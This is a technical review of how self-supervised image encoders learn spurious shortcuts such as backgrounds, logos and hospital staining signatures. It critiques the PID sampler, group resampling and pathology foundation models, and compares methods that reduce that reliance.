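In almost all of Qiang and colleagues' reported tests, an encoder trained on batches from their PID sampler was more accurate than one trained on random batches. Four of the tests use shifted data. But accuracy on the hardest images stayed very low. The sampler also gave similar gains on datasets with no known shortcut, so the results don't establish that it works by removing shortcuts.

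### Four tests on shifted data

The table gives the main results. The ColoredMNIST test images have reversed colours. The PACS figures are for paintings, a style the encoder hadn't seen in its training on photographs, sketches and cartoons.

| Test | SSL method | Random batches | PID sampler | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | SimCLR | 19.2% | 24.9% | +5.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | MAE | 17.6% | 22.1% | +4.5 |
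| Waterbirds, average | SimCLR | 76.2% | 78.0% | +1.8 |
| Waterbirds, average | MAE | 74.9% | 77.2% | +2.3 |
| ColoredMNIST | SimCLR | 12.7% | 23.5% | +10.8 |
| ColoredMNIST | MAE | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 |
| PACS, paintings | SimCLR | 74.3% | 79.2% | +4.9 |
| PACS, paintings | BYOL | 64.5% | 70.8% | +6.3 |

On Waterbirds, accuracy improved more in the worst group than on average. If the test set was the standard one of 5,794 images and the worst group was one of the two waterbird groups, SimCLR classified about 104 more images correctly with the sampler, about 37 of them in the worst group. That group makes up 11% of the images but accounts for 35% of SimCLR's improvement and 22% of MAE's.

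The encoders still perform poorly. Even with the sampler, SimCLR misclassifies three quarters of the worst group, while random guessing would misclassify half. A classifier that labeled every bird a landbird would score 77.8% on the standard test set, and only one of the four average accuracies is higher, by 0.2 points.

Much of this may come from the probe. Qiang and colleagues don't specify whether they fitted it to skewed or balanced labels. With group-balanced labels, even a useless encoder should give about 50% in every group, so a worst-group accuracy of 19.2% suggests skewed labels. Hamidieh and colleagues, who did balance the labels, got 43.8% on the worst group with plain SimCLR, but their average was only 47.5%, so their encoder wasn't necessarily better than the one that scored 19.2%. The gain from the sampler could mean that the encoder represents birds better, or only that the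 probe relies less on the background.

More pretraining data seems to matter far more than the sampler. Hamidieh and colleagues tested a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet, again with a balanced probe, and it reached 78.8% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group.

The ColoredMNIST results are hard to interpret because the description of the dataset is unclear. The task has ten digit classes, and 10% of the labels are random. During training, images of class 0 are red and images of class 1 are green with 77.5% probability, and otherwise have another random colour. On a literal reading, colour could mislead a classifier only about 0s and 1s, which are roughly a fifth of the digits. An encoder with 12.7% accuracy would then also be failing on most of the other digits, which colour couldn't explain.

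More probably, each of the ten digits has its own colour, and the 0 and the 1 are only examples. Guessing would then score 10%, and a classifier that used only shape would score about 90%. On this reading, SimCLR with random batches is barely better than guessing, and its accuracy with the sampler, 23.5%, is about a sixth of the way from 10% to 90%. If the task instead has two classes, as in the original dataset, 23.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Either way, the encoder with the sampler still fails on most images.

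The most encouraging result was on PACS, where accuracy rose more on paintings than on the three familiar styles. The average gain on the familiar styles was 2.3 points for SimCLR and 1.6 for BYOL. The gap between familiar styles and paintings shrank from 11.9 to 9.3 points for SimCLR and from 19.2 to 14.6 for BYOL.

Accuracy on paintings also had more room to improve. SimCLR made 19% fewer errors on paintings and 16% fewer on the familiar styles, nearly the same reduction. For BYOL the reductions were 18% and 10%, so the sampler does seem to have helped it more with the unfamiliar style. Unlike Waterbirds, PACS tests on a new style instead of reversing a correlation, so it doesn't directly measure reliance on a shortcut.

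OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in four domains: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs. Qiang and colleagues trained SimCLR on one domain and tested it on another, for all 12 combinations. The sampler raised accuracy in every combination, by 1.4 to 6.8 points, and the average rose from 65.1% to 68.0%.

This result doesn't quite fit the theory. If pretraining used only images from the source domain, every random batch already came from a single domain, so the sampler can't have helped by making the domain constant. It may have matched the images on something else, such as the background within a domain, or the encoder may have become better at recognising objects in general.

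### Missing intervals and errors in the tables

Qiang and colleagues average all their results over five runs and give intervals for most of their tests on ordinary data, but for none of the four tests on shifted data. With 642 images in the worst Waterbirds group, an accuracy near 22% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of test images alone. Training adds more variation. Hamidieh and colleagues list a spread of 1.8 points for the worst-group accuracy of plain SimSiam on Waterbirds. A gain of 4.5 or 5.7 points is probably more than noise, but it's small enough that the intervals are still needed.

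The published PACS averages don't match the columns they summarise.

| Method | Published average | Mean of the four styles |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| SimCLR with PID sampler | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| BYOL | 74.2% | 78.9% |
| BYOL with PID sampler | 78.9% | 81.7% |

The gains are 4.3 and 4.7 points using the published averages, but 2.9 and 2.8 using plain means. Counting paintings more heavily would lower the averages, but if the other three styles were weighted equally, each row would need a different weight for paintings to match the published figure. The figures for individual styles are therefore a better guide than the averages.

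Two rows are also probably swapped in the results for encoders fine-tuned on 1% of the ImageNet labels. After 200 epochs of pretraining, the sampler appears to lower BYOL's accuracy from 54.8% to 46.5% and raise MoCo's from 43.8% to 57.4%. Swapping the two rows with the sampler gives gains of 2.6 points for BYOL and 2.7 for MoCo. These are close to the gains after 1,000 epochs, 2.6 and 1.6 points, so a swap is much more plausible than the results as reported.

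Qiang and colleagues overstate some of their gains in the text. They write that the sampler improves every method by at least 2%, but on ImageNet-100 the gains for SwAV, Barlow Twins and MoCo are 1.2, 1.8 and 1.9 points. They also report a gain of more than 3% in top-1 accuracy with 1% or 10% of the labels after 1,000 epochs, but the largest gain in the corresponding table rows is 2.8 points.

None of these errors would reverse the overall pattern of improvement. But they make it harder to rely on differences of a few points, especially since the table has no confidence intervals and no independent group appears to have published a replication. The code is public, so others could attempt one.

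### Similar gains without a known shortcut

Most of the experiments measure general accuracy or transfer to new tasks. Qiang and colleagues count transfer, few-shot learning and training with few labels as out-of-distribution tests because the tasks are new. None of these tests has a known shortcut whose relation to the label changes.

| Test | Methods compared | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, linear probe | 7 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
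| ImageNet, linear probe, 400 epochs | 7 | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| ImageNet, linear probe, 1,000 epochs | 7 | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Object detection, Pascal VOC 2007 | 6 | 2.3 to 3.4 |
| Object detection, COCO | 6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Few-shot classification, three datasets | 3 | 1.3 to 11.8 |

The detection scores are average precision, which measures how well the model both finds objects and labels them. In few-shot classification, the model learns new classes from one or five labelled examples of each.

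The gains on ordinary ImageNet images are about as large as the average gain on OfficeHome, which isn't what the theory would lead one to expect. In the colour example, the balanced classifier was 15 points less accurate than the ordinary one when the correlation held. ImageNet's test images have much the same backgrounds as its training images, so an encoder that stopped using backgrounds would lose some useful information. It could still be more accurate if it learned more about the objects instead. But the encoder may simply have improved in every respect, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

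In few-shot learning on Omniglot, the sampler raised SimCLR's accuracy from 81.7% to 91.2% with one example of each of 20 characters. This result is stranger because Omniglot's handwritten characters are on a plain background, with no scenery to suppress. The sampler might have matched the characters on the thickness or slant of their strokes, but no one has checked.

MAE gained 4.5 points on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 5.7 for SimCLR, and 9.8 points on ColoredMNIST, compared with 10.8. MAE doesn't compare images, so it should have gained much less than SimCLR if the gains came mainly from removing a cue for telling images apart.

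BYOL has no negatives either, but it had the largest gain on the PACS paintings. It uses batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's mean over the batch and divides by its spread. If all the images in a batch show water, subtracting the mean may remove part of what the water contributes to the features. This could explain a benefit for BYOL, but standard MAE doesn't use batch normalisation.

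Much of the improvement may therefore come from something other than the published mechanism. One possible cause is that the batches are harder. Images with similar estimates of $s$ probably look alike in many ways, so a contrastive encoder has to use finer details to distinguish them. Robinson and colleagues found that harder negatives change which features an encoder learns, and this effect doesn't depend on $s$ being a shortcut. Another possible cause is that the sampler shows some images more often than others, which could also affect MAE.

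Qiang and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from the extra autoencoder. A probe on the autoencoder's own features reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for SimCLR. Starting SimCLR from the autoencoder's weights instead of random ones lowered its accuracy slightly, to 68.7%. SimCLR with the sampler reached 73.3%. They describe this as a test on ImageNet, but the 70.2% and 73.3% figures match their results for the much smaller ImageNet-100.

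This control rules out the idea that SimCLR benefits from inheriting the autoencoder's features, but it doesn't test whether the estimate of $s$ matters. To test that, one could build batches of similar images another way, such as from nearest neighbours in an ordinary encoder's embedding space. If those batches gave the same improvement, the causal model would be unnecessary. A second control could keep the sampler's groups but shuffle the order of the batches between epochs, and count how often each image appears. The original control also measures only ordinary accuracy, so it can't show where the gain on the worst group comes from.

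Qiang and colleagues also tested smaller batches on ImageNet. As they reduced the batch from 4,096 images towards 128, BYOL's accuracy fell quickly, but with the sampler it stayed stable over a wide range. This could be useful to anyone with limited memory. The experiment again measured ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show whether small matched batches protect the worst group.

### Resampling when the groups are known

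The PID sampler has to guess the shortcut. Hamidieh and colleagues removed this difficulty by using the true group labels to choose SimSiam's training images. They tried three versions of the training set:

- Balancing resampled the groups to match their proportions in the validation set.
- Downsampling discarded images until every group was as small as the smallest.
- Upsampling repeated images until every group was as large as the largest.

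They then fitted group-balanced probes as usual. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, with the change from the original training set in brackets.

| Dataset | Original | Balancing | Downsampling | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 75.8% (−1.7) | 77.8% (+0.3) | 81.6% (+4.1) |
| ColoredMNIST | 80.7% | 72.0% (−8.7) | 70.1% (−10.6) | 75.4% (−5.3) |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 38.5% (−3.8) | 46.2% (+3.9) | 45.1% (+2.7) |
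| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 35.2% (−8.3) | 29.0% (−14.4) | 24.1% (−19.4) |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 51.3% (+3.0) | 48.8% (+0.5) | 48.0% (−0.3) |

The changes are as published, so a few differ by 0.1 percentage points from what you would get by subtracting the rounded accuracies. The paper's summary of this experiment gives 75.4% as the original accuracy on ColoredMNIST, but that is the accuracy after upsampling. The published changes use 80.7% as the original accuracy.

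Worst-group accuracy fell in nine of the 15 comparisons. Each of the three strategies lowered it by about 4 points on average across the five datasets, mostly because of large drops on Spurious CIFAR-10 and ColoredMNIST. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that resampling during pretraining doesn't consistently help, even with known groups and balanced labels for the probe.

Many of the individual changes may be noise. On Spurious CIFAR-10, the original encoder's worst-group accuracy has a spread of 8.9 points, so a fall of 8.3 could easily be noise, though a fall of 19.4 is less likely to be. On MetaShift, the spread is 2.3 points and no change exceeds 4. The losses on ColoredMNIST are clearer, at two to four times the spread of 2.7 points. On Waterbirds, the original encoder was close to guessing and remained so under every strategy.

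Training on fewer distinct images is one likely reason for the poor results. Downsampling each group in the Waterbirds training set to the size of the smallest would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. If training still ran for the 800 epochs listed for this dataset, with batches of 64, the encoder would also receive about 2,800 updates instead of 60,000.

Upsampling keeps all the images but repeats the rare ones. The 56 waterbirds on land would each appear about 62 times per epoch to match the 3,498 landbirds on land. A quarter of every batch would come from the same 56 photographs. Random crops make the repeats differ, but they can't add new birds or scenery, so the encoder may learn to recognise those particular photographs.

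The average accuracies fit this explanation for some datasets. On Spurious CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.1% with downsampling and to 57.4% with upsampling, which suggests that the whole encoder got worse. On CelebA, where the smallest group still has many images, upsampling raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 86.3%. It also raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points, not far below the 5.6-point gain from the best setting of LateTVG.

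Balancing also addresses only part of the problem, because an encoder can suppress the class even when the background doesn't predict it. Balanced groups still make the class more useful to learn, so balancing would probably help somewhat if the number of distinct images stayed the same.

A fairer test would keep the number of distinct images fixed, for example by drawing skewed and balanced training sets of equal size from a large collection, without repeats. Gentler reweighting might also do less damage. LA-SSL, which repeats the images that an encoder learns slowly, improved results on shifted data by a few points without using group labels.

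The experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues is at most indirect evidence against the PID sampler. They changed the proportions of the groups in the whole dataset, while the PID sampler is meant to make the images in each batch alike. They also used only SimSiam, which has no negatives. Still, their results show that breaking the correlation between shortcut and label doesn't guarantee a better encoder.

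### Negatives that share a known attribute

If the shortcut is known and the method is contrastive, there is a more direct approach than balancing. The loss can compare each anchor only with negatives that have the same value of the shortcut. For an anchor with background $z$, this gives

$$\ell_z = -\ln\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{i:\,z_i=z}e^{s_i^-/\tau}},$$

where $z_i$ is the background of the $i$-th negative. Here $s^+$ and $s_i^-$ are similarities, as in the InfoNCE loss.

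This loss compares each anchor only with negatives that share its background, so background information can't lower it, just as in a batch with a single background. The batch can stay mixed, and no image has to be discarded or repeated, but each anchor has fewer comparisons. In a random batch of 256 Waterbirds images, about 190 have land backgrounds and 66 have water, so an anchor on water has only about a quarter of the usual candidates.

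Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Conditional Contrastive Learning* and applied it to speech, to data with sensitive attributes such as gender, and to images from several domains, where they drew negatives from the anchor's own domain. The embeddings contained much less information about the unwanted attribute and remained useful for later tasks.

Cheng, Goh and colleagues (2020) had used a similar restriction in *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals*. Recordings of brain and heart activity differ a lot between people, so an encoder can tell two recordings apart by recognising the person. Drawing the negatives from the same person prevents this. They found that this loss improved performance when they fine-tuned the encoder with labels.

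One can also edit the images to match. *Improving Domain-Invariance in Self-Supervised Learning via Batch Styles Standardization* (Scalbert, Vakalopoulou and Couzinié-Devy, 2023) gave all the images in a batch a common style by altering their frequency components. With SimCLR, this outperformed earlier methods on unseen domains. The method comes closer to the intervention that defines a PID, since the same photograph can appear in different styles. But changing a picture's style is much easier than replacing its background, so this doesn't solve the Waterbirds problem.

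Same-attribute negatives require a label for the attribute, or at least a reliable estimate of it. If the label is coarse, such as "land or water", the encoder can still use the waves and the trees. Same-attribute negatives also discourage the encoder from learning the attribute, which a later user may need. For example, an encoder trained to ignore who produced a heart recording would be a poor choice for identifying patients.

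When the shortcut is known and the method is contrastive, the evidence favours using negatives that share the anchor's shortcut attribute over balancing the groups. The attribute then no longer helps the model tell the positive from the negatives, and the experiments on speech and biosignals also support this approach. Upsampling may be worth trying when even the smallest group has thousands of different images, as the CelebA result suggests, but the results on the other datasets give little reason to rely on it.

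The PID sampler is promising but unproven when the shortcut is unknown. Its gains are consistent across many tests, and the PACS results with BYOL suggest some extra benefit on unfamiliar data. These results don't show what causes the gains, and the similar gains for MAE are evidence against the proposed cause. The missing experiment would compare four kinds of batches on Waterbirds: random images, generally similar images, images chosen by the PID sampler, and images that share the true background. Each model would be trained for the same number of updates and tested with both skewed and balanced probes. If the PID sampler did no better than batches of generally similar images, there would be no reason to train the autoencoder.

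## Shortcuts found in large pretrained models

Most of the experiments described so far used small datasets with a known shortcut. Large encoders train on millions of images from many sources, where no single background goes with a class as consistently as in Waterbirds, but they still learn shortcuts. Some match photographs by a logo or by the people in them, and others pick up which hospital prepared a tissue sample. Many large encoders also represent the core feature well, unlike the SimSiam encoder that learned almost nothing about the birds in Waterbirds. The harm from a shortcut therefore depends heavily on the classifier fitted to the embeddings.

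### Clever Hans effects

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' body language. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, use his name for encoders that correctly represent two images as similar but for the wrong reason. The numbers below come from the preprint of the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published.

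They examined SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP, which learns by matching images from the internet to their captions with a contrastive loss. To see which features each encoder used, they applied a method called BiLRP. It starts from the similarity of two images, the dot product of their embeddings:

$$\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

BiLRP traces each number $\Phi_k$ back through the network and divides it among the regions of the image. To calculate how much a pair of regions, one from each image, contributes to the similarity, it multiplies their shares for each $k$ and adds up the products. If the largest contributions connect two logos, the logos are the main reason the embeddings are close. The method needs no labels, but a person still has to decide whether the feature is a shortcut.

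CLIP based its similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks on text in the corner of the images, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins based theirs on the trucks. In photographs of fish, all three encoders responded to the people in the picture and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to cropping in SimCLR and Barlow Twins, since a person in the middle of a photograph is enough to match its crops. Faces and text help CLIP match an image to its caption.

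They then fitted linear classifiers for 8 truck classes and 16 fish classes from ImageNet, and tested them on images where the shortcut no longer helped. To make these test sets, they added a logo to every truck image, and for the fish they kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
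| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The supervised network also lost 2.0 points on the fish, so the images with people may simply be harder. Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more than the supervised network, SimCLR 1.6 more and CLIP 0.7 more. These losses are real but modest, and far smaller than those on Waterbirds.

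Kauffmann and colleagues provided the best evidence that CLIP's errors came from text by removing the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images barely changed.

They also fitted a classifier for COVID-19 to embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images. Its class-balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images from one of the two data sources (10 of 25 images, with a standard error of about 10 points). BiLRP showed that written annotations on the X-rays made the COVID-19 images similar. All the COVID-19 images in the training set came from the same source as these false positives, and 94% of the other training images came from elsewhere, so predicting the label from the source alone would have been correct for about 94%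 of the training images. An encoder that ignored the annotations could therefore have led to the same errors if it represented the source in some other way.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such effects come more from the learning method than from the data. The fish results fit this, because training with crops does little to make an encoder use features other than the person. The difference between CLIP and SimCLR on the garbage trucks is weaker evidence, since the two models differ in training data as well as method.

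### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue samples in slightly different ways, which leaves a signature of each laboratory in the colours and textures of its scans. Pathology encoders train on small patches of these scans, often from thousands of slides or more, and every patch contains its laboratory's signature.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten large encoders on 2,000 patches of five tissue types from five hospitals and other suppliers. Logistic regression on the encoders' embeddings identified the source of a patch with at least 93% accuracy, but it was less accurate for tissue type, at about 69% to 83% for most encoders.

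A classifier could still ignore the signature, so de Jong and colleagues also measured how strongly it shapes the embedding space. They looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and defined a robustness index,

$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same tissue type}}{\text{neighbours from the same hospital}},$$

with both counts summed over all patches. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had a score of 0.74.

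An encoder that grouped patches perfectly by tissue and ignored the hospital would have an index of about 4 on this dataset, because about a quarter of the neighbours would still come from the same hospital by chance. De Jong and colleagues incorrectly say that the index would go to infinity for an ideal encoder. An encoder that represented neither tissue nor hospital would score about 1, so Virchow2's 1.2 is far from ideal, but not as far as their definition suggests.

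The signature also affected the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which mislabels a patch when neighbours from the wrong class mislead it. For tissue types with patches from all five hospitals, a fifth of these wrong-class neighbours should come from the patch's own hospital if hospitals don't matter. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. All 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital could be identified with 88–98% accuracy.

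PathoROB's version of the index ignores neighbours that share both tissue class and hospital, because they don't show which of the two matters more. It compares neighbours of the same class from other hospitals with neighbours of other classes from the same hospital. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that on Camelyon, a set of lymph node images with and without breast cancer, fewer than half of the patches have either kind of neighbour among their nearest 11. Only those patches count towards the score, and which ones they are depends on the encoder.

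Grisi and colleagues instead find the five nearest neighbours of each kind, however far away they are, and compare the average distances. The margin is positive if patches of the same class from other hospitals are closer. Of the 20 pathology encoders they tested on Camelyon, 13 had a positive median margin and seven a negative one. Nearest-neighbour classification still identified tumours with a balanced accuracy of at least 92.6% for every encoder, so all of them clearly represent the disease, but they differ in how strongly the hospital affects which patches are close together.

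Like average accuracy, the median margin also hides the most vulnerable patches. The share of patches with a zero or negative margin ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. On two other benchmarks the medians were mostly higher, but the worst tenth of patches still had a negative average margin for every encoder.

### When hospital and diagnosis co-occur

A hospital signature is most harmful when one hospital supplies most of the cancer cases. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, using lymph node images from two Dutch hospitals, in Nijmegen and Utrecht. They fitted linear probes to embeddings from nine pathology encoders, using four sets of 30,000 labelled patches.

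| Tumour patches, Nijmegen / Utrecht | Normal patches, Nijmegen / Utrecht | Training accuracy from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 / 7,500 | 7,500 / 7,500 | 50% |
| 10,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 10,000 | 67% |
| 12,500 / 2,500 | 2,500 / 12,500 | 83% |
| 15,000 / 0 | 0 / 15,000 | 100% |

The test set always had normal patches from Nijmegen and tumour patches from Utrecht, the reverse of the last row. A probe that had learned to associate Nijmegen with cancer would get every test patch wrong.

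With balanced labels, accuracy was above 90%. It dropped noticeably in the third set, and in the last set it fell below the 50% expected from guessing, to around 20% for the worst encoders. The encoders were frozen, so only the labels had changed. The balanced result shows that the encoders' output contained information about tumours throughout.

In the last set, the labels fit either task, recognising cancer or recognising the hospital. Accuracy below 50% means the probes relied more on the hospital than on cancer. This resembles the four-group case with only the usual pairings of class and shortcut, where a max-margin probe fails on the unusual pairings if the shortcut's direction in the embedding is stronger than the class's.

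The third set is more realistic. It has 5,000 counterexamples, but Kömen and colleagues took 2,500 patches from each slide, so each unusual pairing comes from about one slide. A probe can learn the peculiarities of that slide without learning what tumours have in common across hospitals. More slides with fewer patches each would probably help more than adding patches from the same slides.

### What corrections achieve

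The usual correction is stain normalisation, which adjusts an image's colours to match a reference. In the same experiments, normalisation made the hospital harder to recognise, but for most encoders, linear probes still identified it from the lymph node images with over 97% accuracy. Normalisation improved accuracy in the skewed sets, but accuracy in the last set remained below 50%.

Normalisation can also remove useful information. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, researchers trained classifiers for molecular subtypes on two public collections and tested them on 289 cases from a hospital in Erlangen that was not in the training data. Normalisation lowered the average area under the ROC curve on these cases from 0.761 to 0.688 with one encoder (UNI) and from 0.753 to 0.701 with another (CTransPath).

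Changing the encoder has given larger improvements. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to staining and scanners. The average PathoROB index over three datasets rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every encoder improved. The gains were largest on Camelyon.

| Encoder | Index on Camelyon | After fine-tuning |
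|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.926 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 |

None of the fine-tuning images came from the Camelyon hospitals, so the encoders hadn't simply learned to ignore those hospitals' signatures. Before fine-tuning, an automatic clustering of Phikon-v2's embeddings partly matched the hospitals and didn't match the presence of cancer at all. After fine-tuning, the clustering partly matched the presence of cancer and no longer matched the hospitals.

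Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off with performance on other tasks, and average scores rose on all three of their benchmark collections. But on one of them, THUNDER, four of the ten encoders became slightly less accurate with a linear probe, by up to 1.1 points. The researchers work for Waiv, the company that releases the fine-tuned models, so an independent replication would be valuable. The index describes only which images are neighbours, and a classifier trained on labels as skewed as those of Kömen and colleagues could still rely on whatever remains of the signature.

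When the hospital of each training image is known, balancing the labels is a simpler first step, and in the two-hospital experiment this alone raised accuracy above 90%. It isn't always possible, because a specialist cancer centre may have no healthy patients to contribute.

### Backgrounds and captions in CLIP

CounterAnimal, a 2024 benchmark, tests CLIP on photographs of animals in common and less common surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that accuracy differed between the two settings by more than 5 points for every CLIP model in the original study. The difference was about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on the DataComp dataset and about 6 for a larger ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B.

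The background explains at most part of these gaps. For these two models, the gap hardly changed when the researchers isolated the animal from its surroundings before classifying it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar species. For example, an animal in an unusual place may also be further from the camera. CounterAnimal shows that CLIP does worse on the less common photographs, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

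Waterbirds is better for this purpose because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million image-text pairs:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Accuracy on waterbirds falls 18 points when the background changes. That is a large drop for a model trained on so much varied data, but its worst-group accuracy is still far above the 48.3% of the SimSiam encoder trained only on the Waterbirds dataset.

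An image encoder trained to match images with captions only needs to represent what helps identify the right caption, so it can leave out details the caption doesn't mention. Bleeker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* by adding easily identified information to both an image and its captions, much as Chen and colleagues added random bits to photographs. They conclude that models trained with contrastive losses mostly learn features that make pairs easy to tell apart, which are not necessarily the features a later task needs.

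A planted identifier is a much more reliable cue than anything in ordinary captions, so the experiment shows that the loss allows this kind of shortcut, but not how often models learn one from web data. The logos on the garbage trucks are a more natural example. If captions often repeat the text in an image, reading that text is a good way to match images with captions.

### Why SSL can still be more robust than supervised training

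In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) found that representations learned by SSL methods and autoencoders generalised better than supervised ones under a wide variety of shifts. They tested both synthetic and realistic shifts, including versions of existing datasets in which they could adjust the strength of the shift.

They attribute this to the supervised loss, which rewards only features that predict the label. If the background predicts the label 95% of the time, training strongly favors using the background and does little to make the network learn other features. An SSL loss depends only on the images, so an encoder may represent both the bird and the background even when the background alone would predict most labels.

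Kauffmann and colleagues found that their supervised network was more stable than SimCLR and Barlow Twins on the fish, which seems to contradict this. But that network had learned its features with labels, so training directly encouraged it to represent the fish, whereas the SSL encoders could match two crops using only the people. Whether supervised or self-supervised training does better therefore depends on whether the shortcut is more useful for predicting the training labels or for solving the SSL task.

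The labels used for the probe matter too. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted images by how strongly they contained spurious cues and compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. A CLIP model lost much of its effective robustness when the researchers fitted a linear classifier with ImageNet labels to its image encoder. The encoder was frozen, so the new classifier must have caused the loss.

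A balanced probe can also make a supervised network look much better, as deep feature reweighting did on Waterbirds. Comparing an SSL encoder that uses a balanced probe with ordinary supervised training would therefore unfairly favor the SSL encoder.

Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in the kind of shift. An encoder that keeps many features has a good chance of working on a new drawing style, because some of those features will still be useful. If the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses, as it did in the two-hospital experiment, keeping many features helps only if the probe relies on features other than the shortcut.

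### What scale changes

More training data seems to make pathology encoders more robust. The PathoROB study found a correlation of 0.69 between the two, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Four well-known encoders illustrate the trend. The slide counts below come from Kömen and colleagues' 2024 study, and the last two columns are Grisi and colleagues' results on Camelyon.

| Encoder | Training slides | Parameters | Hospital identified by nearest neighbours | Median margin |
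|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 6,000 | 86 million | 100.0% | −0.20 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 303 million | 99.9% | −0.03 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 1.1 billion | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 631 million | 94.4% | 0.16 |

The margin rises with the number of training slides but not with the number of parameters. Virchow was trained on 250 times as many slides as Phikon, which weakened the hospital signature but did not come close to removing it. The hospital can still be predicted from nearest neighbours in Virchow's embedding space 94% of the time.

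There are several exceptions. Midnight-12k was trained only on slides from TCGA, a public cancer collection, yet it has a median margin of 0.11 on Camelyon and the highest margins on the other two benchmarks, one of which also consists of TCGA images. Hibou-L, the larger of two related models, has a margin of −0.44, compared with −0.09 for Hibou-B. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, has a higher margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it is slightly worse at recognising tumours than any of them.

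In Kömen and colleagues' 2024 study, the newer encoders, which had more training data, generally contained stronger hospital signatures but were also somewhat more accurate in the moderately skewed sets. An encoder can represent the hospital more precisely and still be more robust if it also represents the tissue much better. The accuracy of a linear probe for the hospital is therefore a poor measure of robustness, especially when it is close to 100% for nearly every encoder.

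Adding hospitals might also strengthen the hospital signature. In contrastive training, knowing which of two equally common hospitals an image came from can lower the loss by at most 0.69 nats, while knowing which of 34 it came from can lower it by up to 3.5. So although adding hospitals makes any one of them less likely to dominate a diagnosis, the signature becomes more useful for telling images apart. Most recent pathology encoders use methods from the DINO family, which have no negatives, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly.

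*From What to How* (2025) finds that larger CLIP models are consistently better at separating true examples of a class from images that contain only its spurious cues. CLIP did better on these cues than linear classifiers, but considerably worse when an image contained misleading text.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of scale, because larger models usually also use newer training methods and different data. The fine-tuning results suggest that the training method can matter as much as scale. Fine-tuning raised Prov-GigaPath's index on Camelyon from 0.38 to 0.87, while Virchow, which was originally trained on nearly nine times as many slides, scores 0.75 without fine-tuning.
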